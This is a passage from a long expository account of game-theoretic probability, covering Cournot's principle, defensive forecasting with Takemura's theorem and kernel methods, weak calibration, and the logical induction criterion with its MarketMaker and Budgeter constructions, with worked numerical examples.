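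The assumption is a version of *Cournot's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century French philosopher Augustin Cournot. In its traditional form, the principle holds that a theory of probability relates to the world only by predicting that events of very small probability will not happen. The betting form predicts that nobody will multiply the money they risk by a large factor. Ville's inequality connects the two by showing that large winnings are improbable when the prices are right. For a stock market, the betting form is a kind of efficient market hypothesis.

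The factor needed to discredit a forecaster is a matter of convention. Vovk suggests a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for a related purpose. On this scale, a factor between about 3 and 10 is substantial evidence, one above 10 is strong and one above 100 is decisive, so 60 heads in 100 tosses are substantial evidence against a price of 0.50.

A frequent objection to Cournot's principle is that something improbable always happens. Any given sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, yet one such sequence occurs. The usual reply is that the principle applies only to events that someone named beforehand. Shafer points out that this condition needs less emphasis in betting, because a gambler must bet before the outcome anyway.

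Betting also lets researchers change their plans during a study. Joseph Rhine's laboratory, which studied extrasensory perception, stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked statistically significant and then combined the results. Ordinary significance levels assume a plan fixed in advance, so testing until a lucky streak arrives can make pure guessing look significant. A gambler who bets that a subject will beat chance may stop, continue or design a new experiment at any time, provided that each new bet uses only the capital left from the previous ones. Shafer argues that Cournot's principle can allow this too, but only through a series of extensions that nobody could teach without talking about bets.

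### No probability measure for the whole sequence

The standard theory, which Kolmogorov axiomatized in 1933, starts with a probability measure over all possible sequences of outcomes. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Shafer and Vovk's game needs only a price for the next outcome, announced just before Skeptic bets.

This suits theories that give probabilities for only part of what happens. Vovk uses the inheritance of red-green colour blindness as an example. If the mother carries the gene and the father has normal vision, the theory gives a son a probability of 1/2 of being affected and a daughter a probability of 0. It gives no probability that a particular couple will have a child. To test it with standard tools, a statistician must assume an unknown distribution over couples, whereas Skeptic waits for each birth and bets at the theory's price for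 that family.

Game-theoretic and measure-theoretic probability agree where both apply. If the outcomes follow some probability measure and Forecaster announces that measure's probabilities for each next outcome, Skeptic's capital is a nonnegative martingale. It therefore tends to infinity with probability zero, and any event that is almost sure in the game has probability one. Dawid and Vovk thus obtain the classical law of large numbers from the betting version, for all measures at once. For outcomes of 0 and 1, Vovk later proved that game-theoretic and measure-theoretic tests of forecasts against events of probability zero are equally strong, for all the events that standard theory considers.

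Upper probabilities also have a counterpart in measure theory. In the cloud example, of the many distributions with an average of 0.50, the one that gives the largest probability to a cover of at least 0.8 puts probability 0.625 on exactly 0.8 and the rest on a clear sky. Skeptic's 1.25 shares also cost 0.625. Shafer and colleagues explain that the two calculations agree in general for finite games, so the smallest sufficient capital equals the largest probability compatible with the prices.

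### Beyond coherence

De Finetti's coherence requirement rules out only sure profits. Shafer traces it to Pascal and contrasts it with Ville's requirement that nobody should get rich without risking bankruptcy.

The difference is greatest when forecasts change over time. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) considers a forecaster who gives every possible future a positive probability and revises these probabilities each day. He proves that coherence then does not restrict how the forecasts change from one day to the next, because the forecaster may have learned something that the record does not show.

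Suppose the price of rain on Friday is 0.01 on Monday, 0.99 on Tuesday and 0.01 on Wednesday. These forecasts are coherent, because news might explain each jump and so no bet guarantees a profit. But they fail Ville's test, because a Skeptic can turn 1 dollar into 9,801 dollars without ever risking more than the first dollar. The Skeptic spends that dollar on rain shares on Monday, sells them for 99 dollars on Tuesday, spends all of that on dry-weather shares at 0.01 each, and can sell those for 9,801 dollars on Wednesday.

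### Objections

Dawid and Vovk anticipated the complaint that their game merely restates known theorems in another language, and conceded that it was partly true. They replied that the language shows how little the theorems need to assume, and that the results keep their meaning when no underlying distribution exists. For example, a gambler can bet against a forecaster whose 30% forecasts precede rain half the time without believing that the weather follows a probability measure.

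According to Shafer, Dawid's original approach also puzzled some statisticians. If researchers design each experiment after seeing the last one, a single probability distribution for the whole series would have to include probabilities for the researchers' own decisions. It was unclear whether a test of the forecasts also tested those probabilities. This question does not arise in the game because Skeptic bets only on the outcomes that Forecaster prices.

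*Imprecise probability trees* (2008) raises the philosophical objection that beliefs about Reality's next move seem to play little or no part in the game, although many people think probability is all about beliefs. The paper compares the game with Peter Walley's theory, in which lower and upper probabilities are the rates at which a person is willing to bet. It shows that the two theories correspond closely in many practical situations, so results from one carry over to the other. Vovk thinks that an account of probability based purely on a person's state of mind does not connect the probabilities with what happens.

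Two forecasters can both keep passing Skeptic's tests only if their forecasts become nearly identical. Vovk uses this result, known as *Jeffreys's law*, to answer the worry that forecasters with very different prices might both pass, which would make passing a poor guide to the world. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event a probability of 0.50 and another always gives it 0.60. Skeptic starts with 1 dollar against each and bets as if the right probability were about 0.55, a kind of geometric average of the two. Whatever the outcomes, the product of Skeptic's two capitals grows by the same factor each round. After 1,000 rounds the square root of the product is about 160, so at least one forecaster has lost decisively, with Skeptic's 1 dollar having grown to about 160 dollars or more.

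### The programme since 2001

Measure theory remains the standard foundation, and Shafer and colleagues acknowledge that betting has little place in some subjects, such as the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems. Shafer and Vovk extended their framework in a second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019). *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) developed the mathematics of upper prices for processes with finitely many states, without requiring precise probabilities. In statistics, Vovk points to three papers promoting testing by betting, which Shafer, Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, and Peter Grünwald and colleagues presented for discussion at the Royal Statistical Society between 2021 and 2024. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) places conformal prediction, which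 gives predictions reliable error ranges, in the same tradition. It also notes, as a limit of Dawid's approach, that well-calibrated forecasts need not come from any single coherent probability distribution.

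## 2003 to 2007: defensive forecasting

Shafer and Vovk's 2001 book is about what Skeptic can achieve. In June 2003 they posted a working paper on whether a Forecaster who knows Skeptic's strategy, but not the future, can stop Skeptic from getting rich. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005), the published version, proves that Forecaster can do so by drawing the forecasts at random. A year after the working paper, Akimichi Takemura of the University of Tokyo noticed that the randomness is unnecessary if Skeptic's stakes vary continuously with the price.

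### Good forecasts with a little randomness

Forecaster cannot limit Skeptic's gains if Skeptic and Reality both see the forecast and work together. Suppose Skeptic has capital K. If the price p is below 0.50, Skeptic buys K/(1 − p) shares and Reality makes the event happen. Otherwise Skeptic sells K/p shares and Reality prevents the event. Skeptic never risks more than K, and the capital doubles in every round.

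Vovk and Shafer therefore let Forecaster announce a probability distribution over prices. A fourth player, Random Number Generator, draws the actual price from it, and Reality decides the outcome without seeing the draw. At the start of each round, Skeptic announces a stake function S(p), the number of shares Skeptic will trade at each possible price p. The function may be discontinuous, as long as it is bounded.

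Each round is then a small version of the game in Hart's proof. If Forecaster knew the probability that Reality will choose 1, announcing that probability would hold Skeptic's average gain to zero. By the minimax theorem, Forecaster also has a way of randomizing that works without this knowledge. The theorem requires a finite number of prices, so Forecaster uses a fine grid and Skeptic may keep a tiny advantage. For example, against the rule "buy one share below 0.50, sell one share otherwise", Forecaster can draw 0.499 or 0.500 with equal chances. Skeptic's average gain is then

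½(y − 0.499) + ½(0.500 − y) = 0.0005,

whether the outcome y is 0 or 1.

On a fixed grid, this gain would grow without limit as the rounds continue. Vovk and Shafer make the grid finer in each round, so that the average gains add up to at most a small number ε. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that the theorem fails unless Forecaster computes the forecasts with ever greater precision.

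They also state the guarantee in terms of bets. Forecaster starts with 1 dollar and bets against Random Number Generator, at odds that would be fair if the draws were truly random. Forecaster can ensure that Skeptic's capital is never more than 1 + ε times Forecaster's own. So if Skeptic turns 1 dollar into 1,000, Forecaster has made nearly as much by betting on the draws, which discredits the random number generator.

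Foster, Vohra and their successors had asked only for calibration, on all rounds or on selected ones. Vovk and Shafer's forecasts withstand any betting strategy, including one that tests the law of the iterated logarithm. If Skeptic merges countably many strategies as Ville did, the forecasts withstand all of them at once. Vovk and Shafer caution that if Skeptic merges very many strategies, the capital may grow too slowly to matter in practice.

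They also doubted that Forecaster needed the randomness. A Skeptic who bets differently at 0.25 and just below it must be able to tell the two prices apart, however close they are. No program can do this from approximations to the price, because any function that can be computed from approximations is continuous.

### Takemura's theorem

Suppose that in each round Skeptic announces a continuous stake function S. Forecaster sees it and announces a price p. Reality sees both and decides the outcome y, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p). Takemura's theorem states that Forecaster can prevent the capital from rising in any round, whatever Reality does. *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, proves this in a few lines.

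If S(p) = 0 at some price, Forecaster announces that price. Skeptic makes no trade and gains nothing.

If S has no such root, it is positive at every price or negative at every price, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. If S is always positive, Forecaster announces 1, and Skeptic pays 1 dollar for each share and gets back at most 1 dollar. If S is always negative, Forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic sells shares for nothing and may owe 1 dollar on each. Skeptic cannot gain in either case.

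For example, a Skeptic who thinks the event has a 70% chance might announce S(p) = 0.7 − p, and so buy below 0.70 and sell above it. Forecaster then announces 0.70. A Skeptic who announces S(p) = 2 − p wants to buy at every price, so Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic buys one share for a dollar and either gets the dollar back or loses it.

The theorem lets Skeptic go into unlimited debt and change strategy from round to round. Forecaster needs to see only the current stake function before announcing the price. Reality may also see the price before deciding the outcome, which the randomized version does not allow.

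Forecaster's price is also a fixed point of the function that adds S(p) to p and then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The function's fixed points are the roots of S, the price 1 if S(1) is positive, and the price 0 if S(0) is negative. The logical induction algorithm applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a similar function for many sentences at once.

In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk recalls that he learned the idea from Takemura in June 2004, after a talk by Shafer in Tokyo. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster published a similar idea the same year, and Levin's 1976 lemma about neutral measures already contained it. *Predictions as statements and decisions* extends the betting version to rounds with more than two possible outcomes.

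### From a law of probability to a forecast

The theorem turns any continuous betting strategy into a forecasting method, which the 2005 paper calls defensive forecasting. Forecaster picks a law of probability that the forecasts should obey, finds a continuous strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the law fails, and chooses prices that keep this strategy from gaining, so the law holds for every sequence of outcomes. Many proofs in Shafer and Vovk's book provide suitable strategies, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory provides one.

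The quality of the forecasts depends on the law Skeptic tests. To test the law of large numbers, Skeptic uses one account that always bets a small fraction of its money on the event and another that always bets a small fraction against it. These stakes do not depend on the price, so the combined stake function is constant and has no root unless it is zero. If the fractions are very small, Forecaster announces 1 whenever the outcomes so far add up to more than the forecasts, and 0 whenever they add up to less. The two sums never differ by more than 1, so Forecaster satisfies the law almost perfectly, but the forecasts are useless for planning.

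To get calibrated forecasts, Skeptic must make bets that depend on the price. Let e be a small positive number, and let w(p) be a weight that is 1 at the price 0.30 and falls continuously to 0 at 0.28 and 0.32. One account stakes the fraction e·w(p) of its money on the event, and another stakes the same fraction against it. Both accounts bet only when the price is between 0.28 and 0.32. Similar pairs of accounts cover the other prices.

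Suppose there are 50 such windows, and so 100 accounts with one cent each. By Takemura's theorem the total never exceeds 1 dollar. No account goes into debt, so no account ever grows more than a hundredfold. The logarithm argument that proves the law of large numbers then shows that, in each window, the weighted average of the outcomes differs from that of the forecasts by at most

e + ln(100)/(eW),

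where W is the sum of the weights so far. With e = 0.02 and W = 10,000, the difference is at most 0.043. This holds whatever the weather does.

Forecasters usually know something about the day ahead, such as the air pressure. The weights can depend on these data as well as on the price, so Skeptic can check the forecasts near 0.30 separately for days with low pressure. Forecasts must use the data to pass such checks.

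### The kernel algorithm

As the fraction e shrinks, the combined stake of all the accounts becomes proportional to a simple sum over the past rounds i:

S(p) = Σ k(p, p(i)) · (y(i) − p(i)).

The function k is a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two prices are. Here k(p, q) is the sum, over all windows, of the weight of p times the weight of q. S(p) is positive if the event happened more often than forecast in past rounds with prices similar to p. Forecaster looks for a price at which these past errors balance. Vovk and colleagues call this method K29, after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers.

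A simple kernel is k(p, q) = 1 − |p − q|, which is 1 when the prices are equal and 0 when one price is 0 and the other is 1. In the first round there are no past errors, so Forecaster can choose any price and starts at 0.5.

| Round | Stake function S(p) | Forecast | Outcome | Error y − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5(1 − \|p − 0.5\|) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5(1 − \|p − 0.5\|) − p | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
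| 4 | (1 − \|p − 0.5\|) − p | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |

In round 2 the stake is positive at every price, so Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic buys a quarter of a share and loses 25 cents. In round 3 the errors from the first two rounds, +0.5 and −1, balance at the price 0.5, because the first has full weight at that price and the second has half weight. Skeptic makes no trade in rounds 3 and 4. The forecast for round 5 is about 0.86.

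### Why the errors stay small

Let e(i) = y(i) − p(i) be the error in round i. After n rounds, Skeptic's gain is the sum of k(p(i), p(j))·e(i)·e(j) over all pairs of different rounds, counting each pair once. Forecaster has kept this gain at or below zero. Let D be the same sum with each pair counted twice and each round also paired with itself. Since k(p, p) = 1, D is twice Skeptic's gain plus the sum of the squared errors. Each squared error is at most 1, so D is at most n.

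The kernel 1 − |p − q| is the probability that the prices p and q lie on the same side of a threshold u chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Let A(u) be the sum of the errors in rounds with forecasts up to u, and B(u) the sum in the other rounds. Then A(u)² + B(u)² is the sum of e(i)·e(j) over all pairs of rounds whose forecasts lie on the same side of u. Its average over all thresholds is therefore D, which is at most n. After a million rounds, the errors below a typical threshold add up to at most about 1,000.

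This gives a bound on the *smoothed calibration error*, which weights the rounds by a function w(p) with values between 0 and 1 and without jumps. If the slope of w is never steeper than L, then

|Σ w(p(i))·e(i)| ≤ (√2 + L)·√n.

To see this, let E be the sum of the errors and w′(u) the slope of w at u. The weighted sum equals w(1)·E minus the average of w′(u)·A(u) over all thresholds u. The first term is at most √(2n) in size because E² = (A(u) + B(u))² is at most 2(A(u)² + B(u)²) for every u. The second term is at most L√n in size because the average size of A(u) is at most the square root of the average of A(u)². For weights with slopes up to 1, the error per round is therefore at most 0.024 after 10,000 rounds. The bound is weaker for a narrow window because its sides are steep.

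Vovk proves a bound of order √n for every bounded continuous kernel, including kernels that compare data as well as prices. He also halves the bound by adding a term to S that pulls the forecasts towards 0.5. The halved bound cannot be improved, because Reality has a strategy that forces every forecaster's errors up to it.

These forecasts can agree with the outcomes better than the true probabilities do. For example, a forecaster could announce 0.5 in the first round and then always repeat the previous outcome. The errors cancel from round to round, so their sum is always +0.5 or −0.5. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair and always announces 0.5 typically accumulates a total error of about 500 in a million tosses. On the same coin, the repeating forecaster has a worse Brier score, about 0.5 against 0.25. Finding a fault is harder when forecasts are calibrated in every window and also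 use the data. Vovk has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, but it remained unclear to him in what respect. He calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm, because true probabilities obey the law of the iterated logarithm and these forecasts violate it by being too accurate on average.

### The adversary of 1985

In the 1985 impossibility argument, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.50. The theorem allows Reality to play this way. With the kernel 1 − |p − q| and a first forecast of 0.5, Forecaster announces 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.58, 0.36, 0.54, 0.40 and so on, approaching 0.50 from both sides.

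This follows from the bound on D. Every forecast below 0.50 has an error greater than 0.5. If N of them are at or below 0.40, then A(u) is at least N/2 for every threshold u between 0.40 and 0.50. These thresholds contribute at least 0.1 × N²/4 to D, so N² is at most 40n. In a million rounds, at most 6,324 forecasts can be 0.40 or lower, and by the same reasoning at most 6,324 can be 0.60 or higher.

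In the long run almost all forecasts are therefore close to 0.50, and it rains on about half of the days. The forecasts still fail the old calibration test, because it always rains after 0.4999 and never after 0.5001. To profit from this, a gambler would have to reverse the bet abruptly at 0.50. A gambler with a continuous strategy places almost the same bet at both prices and gains nothing. Vovk and colleagues note that nobody who measures forecasts with finite precision can detect the failure. The impossibility theorem still holds, but it concerns a test that requires infinitely precise prices.

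### The 2005 experiments

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They used the kernel exp(−(p − q)²/(4σ²)) with σ = 0.01, which gives a past forecast 0.01 away from p a weight of 0.78 and one 0.05 away a weight of 0.002. To find a root, the program halved the range of prices ten times, each time keeping the half that had to contain a root, which located the price to within a thousandth. For comparison, they ran Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of ones so far.

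The first 1,000 outcomes were random bits with equal chances of 0 and 1, and on these the kernel method and Laplace's rule gave almost indistinguishable forecasts. The next 1,000 outcomes were all zeros, and the last 1,000 were all ones. The kernel method's forecasts fell fairly quickly after the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but lingered around 0.5 before continuing towards 1. Laplace's rule reacted much more slowly because it gives all past rounds equal weight. Its forecast was still about 0.25 after the zeros and only about 0.5 after the ones.

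The pause at 0.5 follows from the formula. In the random phase, the errors of forecasts near 0.5 had balanced, so S was close to zero there. Forecaster had to accumulate new errors at 0.5 before the root moved. The experiment used a single random sequence and shows how the method behaves, not how well it forecasts real events. The paper cites a separate working paper for the method's good performance on a standard benchmark.

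### Weak calibration

In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2004), Kakade and Foster reached a similar result without gamblers. They call a method *weakly calibrated* if the average of w(p)·(y − p), where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, tends to zero for every weight function w with limited slope. They found a deterministic method that is weakly calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. No deterministic method can achieve ordinary calibration, which uses weights that jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of an interval.

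Their algorithm keeps a running total of errors for each point on a grid of prices and divides the error of each forecast between the two nearest points. Suppose the grid includes 0.45 and 0.55, with totals of +2 and −3. Foster's randomized algorithm draws 0.45 with probability 3/5 and 0.55 with probability 2/5 in a similar situation. Kakade and Foster's announces the average of these, 0.49, and adds 3/5 of the new error to the total at 0.45 and 2/5 to the total at 0.55. If the error is e, the squares of the two totals then add up to

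(2 + 0.6e)² + (−3 + 0.4e)² = 13 + 0.52e².

The terms proportional to e cancel because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3, so the outcome can raise the sum by at most 0.52. With more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a fixed point of a function built from the totals, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists.

Anyone who wants ordinary calibration can round the published forecasts at random. If the forecast is 0.8606, an observer who keeps two decimals uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. The rounded forecasts then have only a small calibration error, even if Reality knows the published number in advance, as long as it doesn't know the direction of the rounding.

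Because the forecasts are public, all players in a repeated game can use the same one. A forecaster announces probabilities for everybody's next moves, and each player rounds them at random and chooses the best reply. Kakade and Foster show that forecasts used often must nearly equal the behaviour they cause. Such forecasts are close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that both weak calibration and the closely related smooth calibration can find fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions in this way. Calibrating forecasts about many events can therefore be as hard as finding those fixed points.

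### Smearing a strategy that jumps

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomized theorem from the deterministic one by *smearing* Skeptic's strategy, which means averaging it over nearby prices.

Skeptic's earlier rule buys one share below 0.50 and sells one otherwise. On a grid of prices 0.001 apart, the smeared strategy has the same payoff as the original at each grid price. Between two grid prices, its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs at both, with more weight on the nearer one. The smeared payoff has no jumps, so Forecaster can find a price at which Skeptic gains almost nothing, whatever the outcome. Here that price is 0.4995, halfway between 0.499 and 0.500. Forecaster announces one of these two grid prices at random instead of 0.4995, using the weights as probabilities, here one half each. Skeptic's average gain from the original rule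 is then the smeared payoff, 0.0005, as in the minimax example.

Forecaster cannot reduce the advantage to exactly zero, because the mixture combines bets that are fair at slightly different prices, but a finer grid makes it as small as desired. The construction also needs little randomness. With two possible outcomes, Forecaster randomizes between only two prices in each round, and these can be arbitrarily close together. In general, Forecaster needs no more prices than there are outcomes.

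### How researchers understand and use the method now

Vovk and Shafer found it awkward to call such forecasts predictions, because they succeed whatever happens, and suggested calling them descriptions of the past. They also concluded that if a forecaster can make any sequence look random by choosing suitable probabilities, the claim that some unknown probability distribution governs a sequence has very little content. Bets can, however, refute a distribution that someone specifies before the observations.

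Perdomo and Recht's 2025 survey treats the method as a general way to design algorithms. The designer writes down the errors to control, and the algorithm chooses each forecast so that the new error cannot point in the same direction as the accumulated ones. In the simplest case, the algorithm is Vovk's forecaster, which repeats the last outcome, although the derivation does not assume that the future resembles the past. For many other problems, the algorithm searches for a root of a function S(p), as in the 2005 paper, and an approximate root is good enough.

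Forecaster can pursue several goals with one algorithm by adding their kernels together. Adding a kernel for calibration to one for accuracy produces calibrated forecasts whose Brier score is nearly as good as that of the best linear formula of limited size. People can also use the forecasts to make decisions, each time choosing the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. In the long run, they will lose little more than with the best single action in hindsight, provided that the consequences of the chosen action vary continuously with the forecast.

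Defensive forecasting also applies to *prediction with expert advice*, where Forecaster hears the forecasts of N experts each day and tries to do about as well as the best of them. In Perdomo and Recht's version, each expert has an account that starts with 1 dollar. Each day the account is multiplied by exp(2d), where d is Forecaster's squared error minus the expert's. If Forecaster's price is the true probability, no account grows on average. Forecaster looks for a price at which the total of all accounts will be the same after either outcome. Averaged with that price as the probability, the new total cannot exceed the old one, so neither outcome can raise it. If there is no such price, a price of 0 or 1 keeps the total from rising. The total starts at N dollars and never rises, so no account can exceed N dollars, and Forecaster's total squared error exceeds the best expert's by at most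 ½ ln N. With 100 experts that is about 2.3, however many days pass. Vovk (2007) points out in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* that the experts may even base their advice on Forecaster's own price, as long as the advice varies continuously with it.

None of these guarantees ensures that the forecasts are good. Forecaster will be about as accurate as the best expert, but all the experts may be poor. Perdomo and Recht also show that a forecaster can easily satisfy a badly chosen test. Suppose the task is to announce, each evening, a level that the next day's rainfall will not exceed on 90% of days. A forecaster can satisfy this test exactly, without any data about rain, by announcing an impossibly high level on nine days out of ten and a negative level on the tenth.

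Recent work uses more demanding tests. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) applies K29 to events that react to the predictions about them, which works because K29 allows the outcome to depend on the announced forecast. Each forecast takes time roughly proportional to the number of past rounds, since the formula for S includes all of them.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, avoid this problem with an algorithm that aims to forecast better than any rule in a given class of weak prediction rules. Two "auditors" replace Skeptic's accounts. One searches for a weak rule that correlates with the forecasting errors, and the other checks whether the errors correlate with the forecasts themselves. Forecaster then picks the price at which the auditors' combined gain changes sign. The second check is much weaker than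 calibration, which would take too many rounds to achieve. On four real data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, the algorithm had a lower Brier score than established methods on two, about electricity and room occupancy, and came close to the best on the other two. It needs only one learning program, whereas the established methods each maintain 100 and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

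## 2016: the logical induction criterion and its algorithm

By 2007 Forecaster could withstand any known continuous strategy, as long as the outcome of each round arrived before the next forecast. In mathematics, a proof may come long after someone needs a price, some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and the price of one statement should be consistent with the prices of others. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined what it means to withstand all efficient traders under these conditions and gave an algorithm that computes prices meeting the definition.

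### A market and a supply of proofs

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a fixed formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a rational price between 0 and 1. As before, a share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A program called a *deductive process* takes Reality's place. Each day it outputs a finite list of proved sentences, which includes every sentence from the earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

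A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it respects connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. If the list contains "A or B", for example, no plausible world makes both A and B false. Nothing else restricts the plausible worlds, so one of them may make "7 > 1 + 1" false until the list rules this out. For any finite set of sentences, a program can find the plausible combinations of true and false by trying them all, but no program can decide in general which combinations agree with all of arithmetic.

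### Traders

On each day, before that day's prices are set, a *trader* produces a trading strategy, which consists of a formula for each of finitely many sentences. The formula gives the number of shares to buy, with a negative number for a sale. It may refer to the prices of that day and of all earlier days, and it may use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x). All of these are continuous, unlike the ordinary reciprocal 1/x, which jumps at zero. A trader is *efficient* if it writes out the formulas for day n in time polynomial in n.

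One of the simplest traders compares a sentence A with "not not A". If A costs p and "not not A" costs q, the trader buys q − p shares of A and sells q − p shares of "not not A". At prices of 0.3 and 0.5, it buys 0.2 shares of A for 6 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not A" for 10 cents. The two sentences are both true or both false in every plausible world, so the shares cancel and the trader keeps 4 cents. In general it gains (q − p)² dollars, without any information about what A means.

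If the gap between the prices stays at 0.2, this trader gains 4 cents every day forever. Narrowing the gap slowly does not stop such traders. If the gap is 1/n on day n, this trader's gains never total more than $1.65, but another trader can multiply the day-n order by n² and gain a dollar a day.

### What counts as exploitation

A trader's *net worth* is its cash plus the value of its shares. The value of the shares depends on which sentences are true, so on each day the trader has one net worth for each world that is plausible that day. A trader *exploits* the market if the set of these values, over all days, is bounded below but not above.

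Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day could be down 49.50 dollars on day 99, because a world in which the sentence is false is still plausible. Publication rules out such worlds, so on day 100 the trader is 50 dollars ahead in every remaining world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −49.50 dollars and has no upper limit.

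A trader can also profit from sentences that the process never settles. Suppose a trader spends 5 dollars on ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten shares of B at 0.30.

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 20 | +15 |
| only A true | 10 | +5 |
| only B true | 10 | +5 |
| neither true | 0 | −5 |

If the process publishes "A or B", the last row is no longer plausible, and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead. This holds even if nobody can ever prove either A or B alone. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

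The definition requires unlimited gains only in some plausible worlds. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor disprove A, and the price of A falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than 1 dollar in total, while the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since A is never disproved, worlds in which A is true remain plausible, and in those worlds the trader's net worth also grows without limit. So if the market resists this trader, the price of an undecidable sentence cannot tend to 0. A similar argument with sales shows that it cannot tend to 1.

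### The criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient (polynomial-time) trader exploits it, and is then called a *logical inductor* for the given deductive process. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, remarks that the definition doesn't depend on it. A market that only had to be unexploitable by linear-time traders would pick up fewer patterns, but it could take less computation.

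The criterion implies that the price of each sentence converges. If the price of A swung between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader who never holds more than one share could buy at 0.40, sell at 0.60 and gain 20 cents on each swing. The limiting prices must also be coherent in de Finetti's sense. For instance, the limiting price of a theorem is 1, since a trader could otherwise buy a share every day after the theorem's publication and gain each time.

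*Market Logic I* reports that an earlier draft of the theory used arbitrage rules to make the prices coherent. A trader who owned a fifth of a share in both A and "not A" could exchange them for 20 cents. At prices of 0.50 and 0.45, the two holdings cost 19 cents together, so traders had a reason to buy them until the prices added up to 1. The published version needs no such rule because it lets traders bet on every logical combination of sentences and values their holdings only in worlds that respect the connectives.

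### MarketMaker: prices against one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable market satisfying the logical induction criterion. They build this market from three subroutines, which they call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets the day's prices so that a single trading strategy gains almost nothing. If the strategy involves only one sentence, this is the root-finding problem that Takemura solved. With more sentences, the trade in each can depend on the prices of the others. Suppose A costs a and B costs b, and the trader buys 1 − a − b shares of A and a − 2b shares of B. If both prices are 0.50, the trader does not trade A and sells half a share of B. Lowering the price of B to 0.25 ends that sale, but now the trader buys a quarter of a share of A. Both trades are zero only at a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, so MarketMaker has to find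 the two prices together.

The proof that suitable prices exist uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point. If the strategy mentions k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. The map extends the one that defensive forecasting uses for a single event to all k sentences at once. It adds to each price the number of shares that the trader would buy and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The map is continuous because the trader's formulas are, so Brouwer's theorem applies.

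At a fixed point the map changes no price, so, as with a single event, the trader buys a sentence there only at a price of 1 and sells it only at a price of 0. Let p(A) be the price of A, S(A) the number of shares the trader buys, and W(A) the value of a share in the world W, either 0 or 1. The trader's gain in W is

S(A)(W(A) − p(A)), summed over all sentences A in the strategy.

None of these terms is positive, so the trader gains nothing. This holds in every world, including worlds that are not plausible.

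The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write out in full. For example, if a trader buys 1 − 2p² shares of one sentence at price p, the fixed point is 1/√2, or 0.70710... MarketMaker therefore accepts any list of rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. On day 10 this limit is 1/1,024 of a dollar, or about a tenth of a cent. The price 0.707 passes because the trader would gain less than a hundredth of a cent in any world. The price 0.71 fails because the trader would sell a fraction of a share and gain more than half a cent if the sentence were false.

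MarketMaker finds such a list by brute force, testing rational price lists one by one. It can test each list exactly because only the truth values of the sentences in the strategy matter, which leaves finitely many cases. The search always succeeds because the trader's gain in each case varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point. Every list close enough to the fixed point therefore passes, and some of those lists are rational.

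A trader who faces these prices every day gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1 dollar in total. MarketMaker doesn't limit the trader's losses.

### Budgeter: a limit on losses

The algorithm merges all efficient traders into one, much as Ville merged gamblers, so that it can stop them all at once. It must first limit how much each one can lose. It does this with Budgeter, which takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and produces a version that never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.

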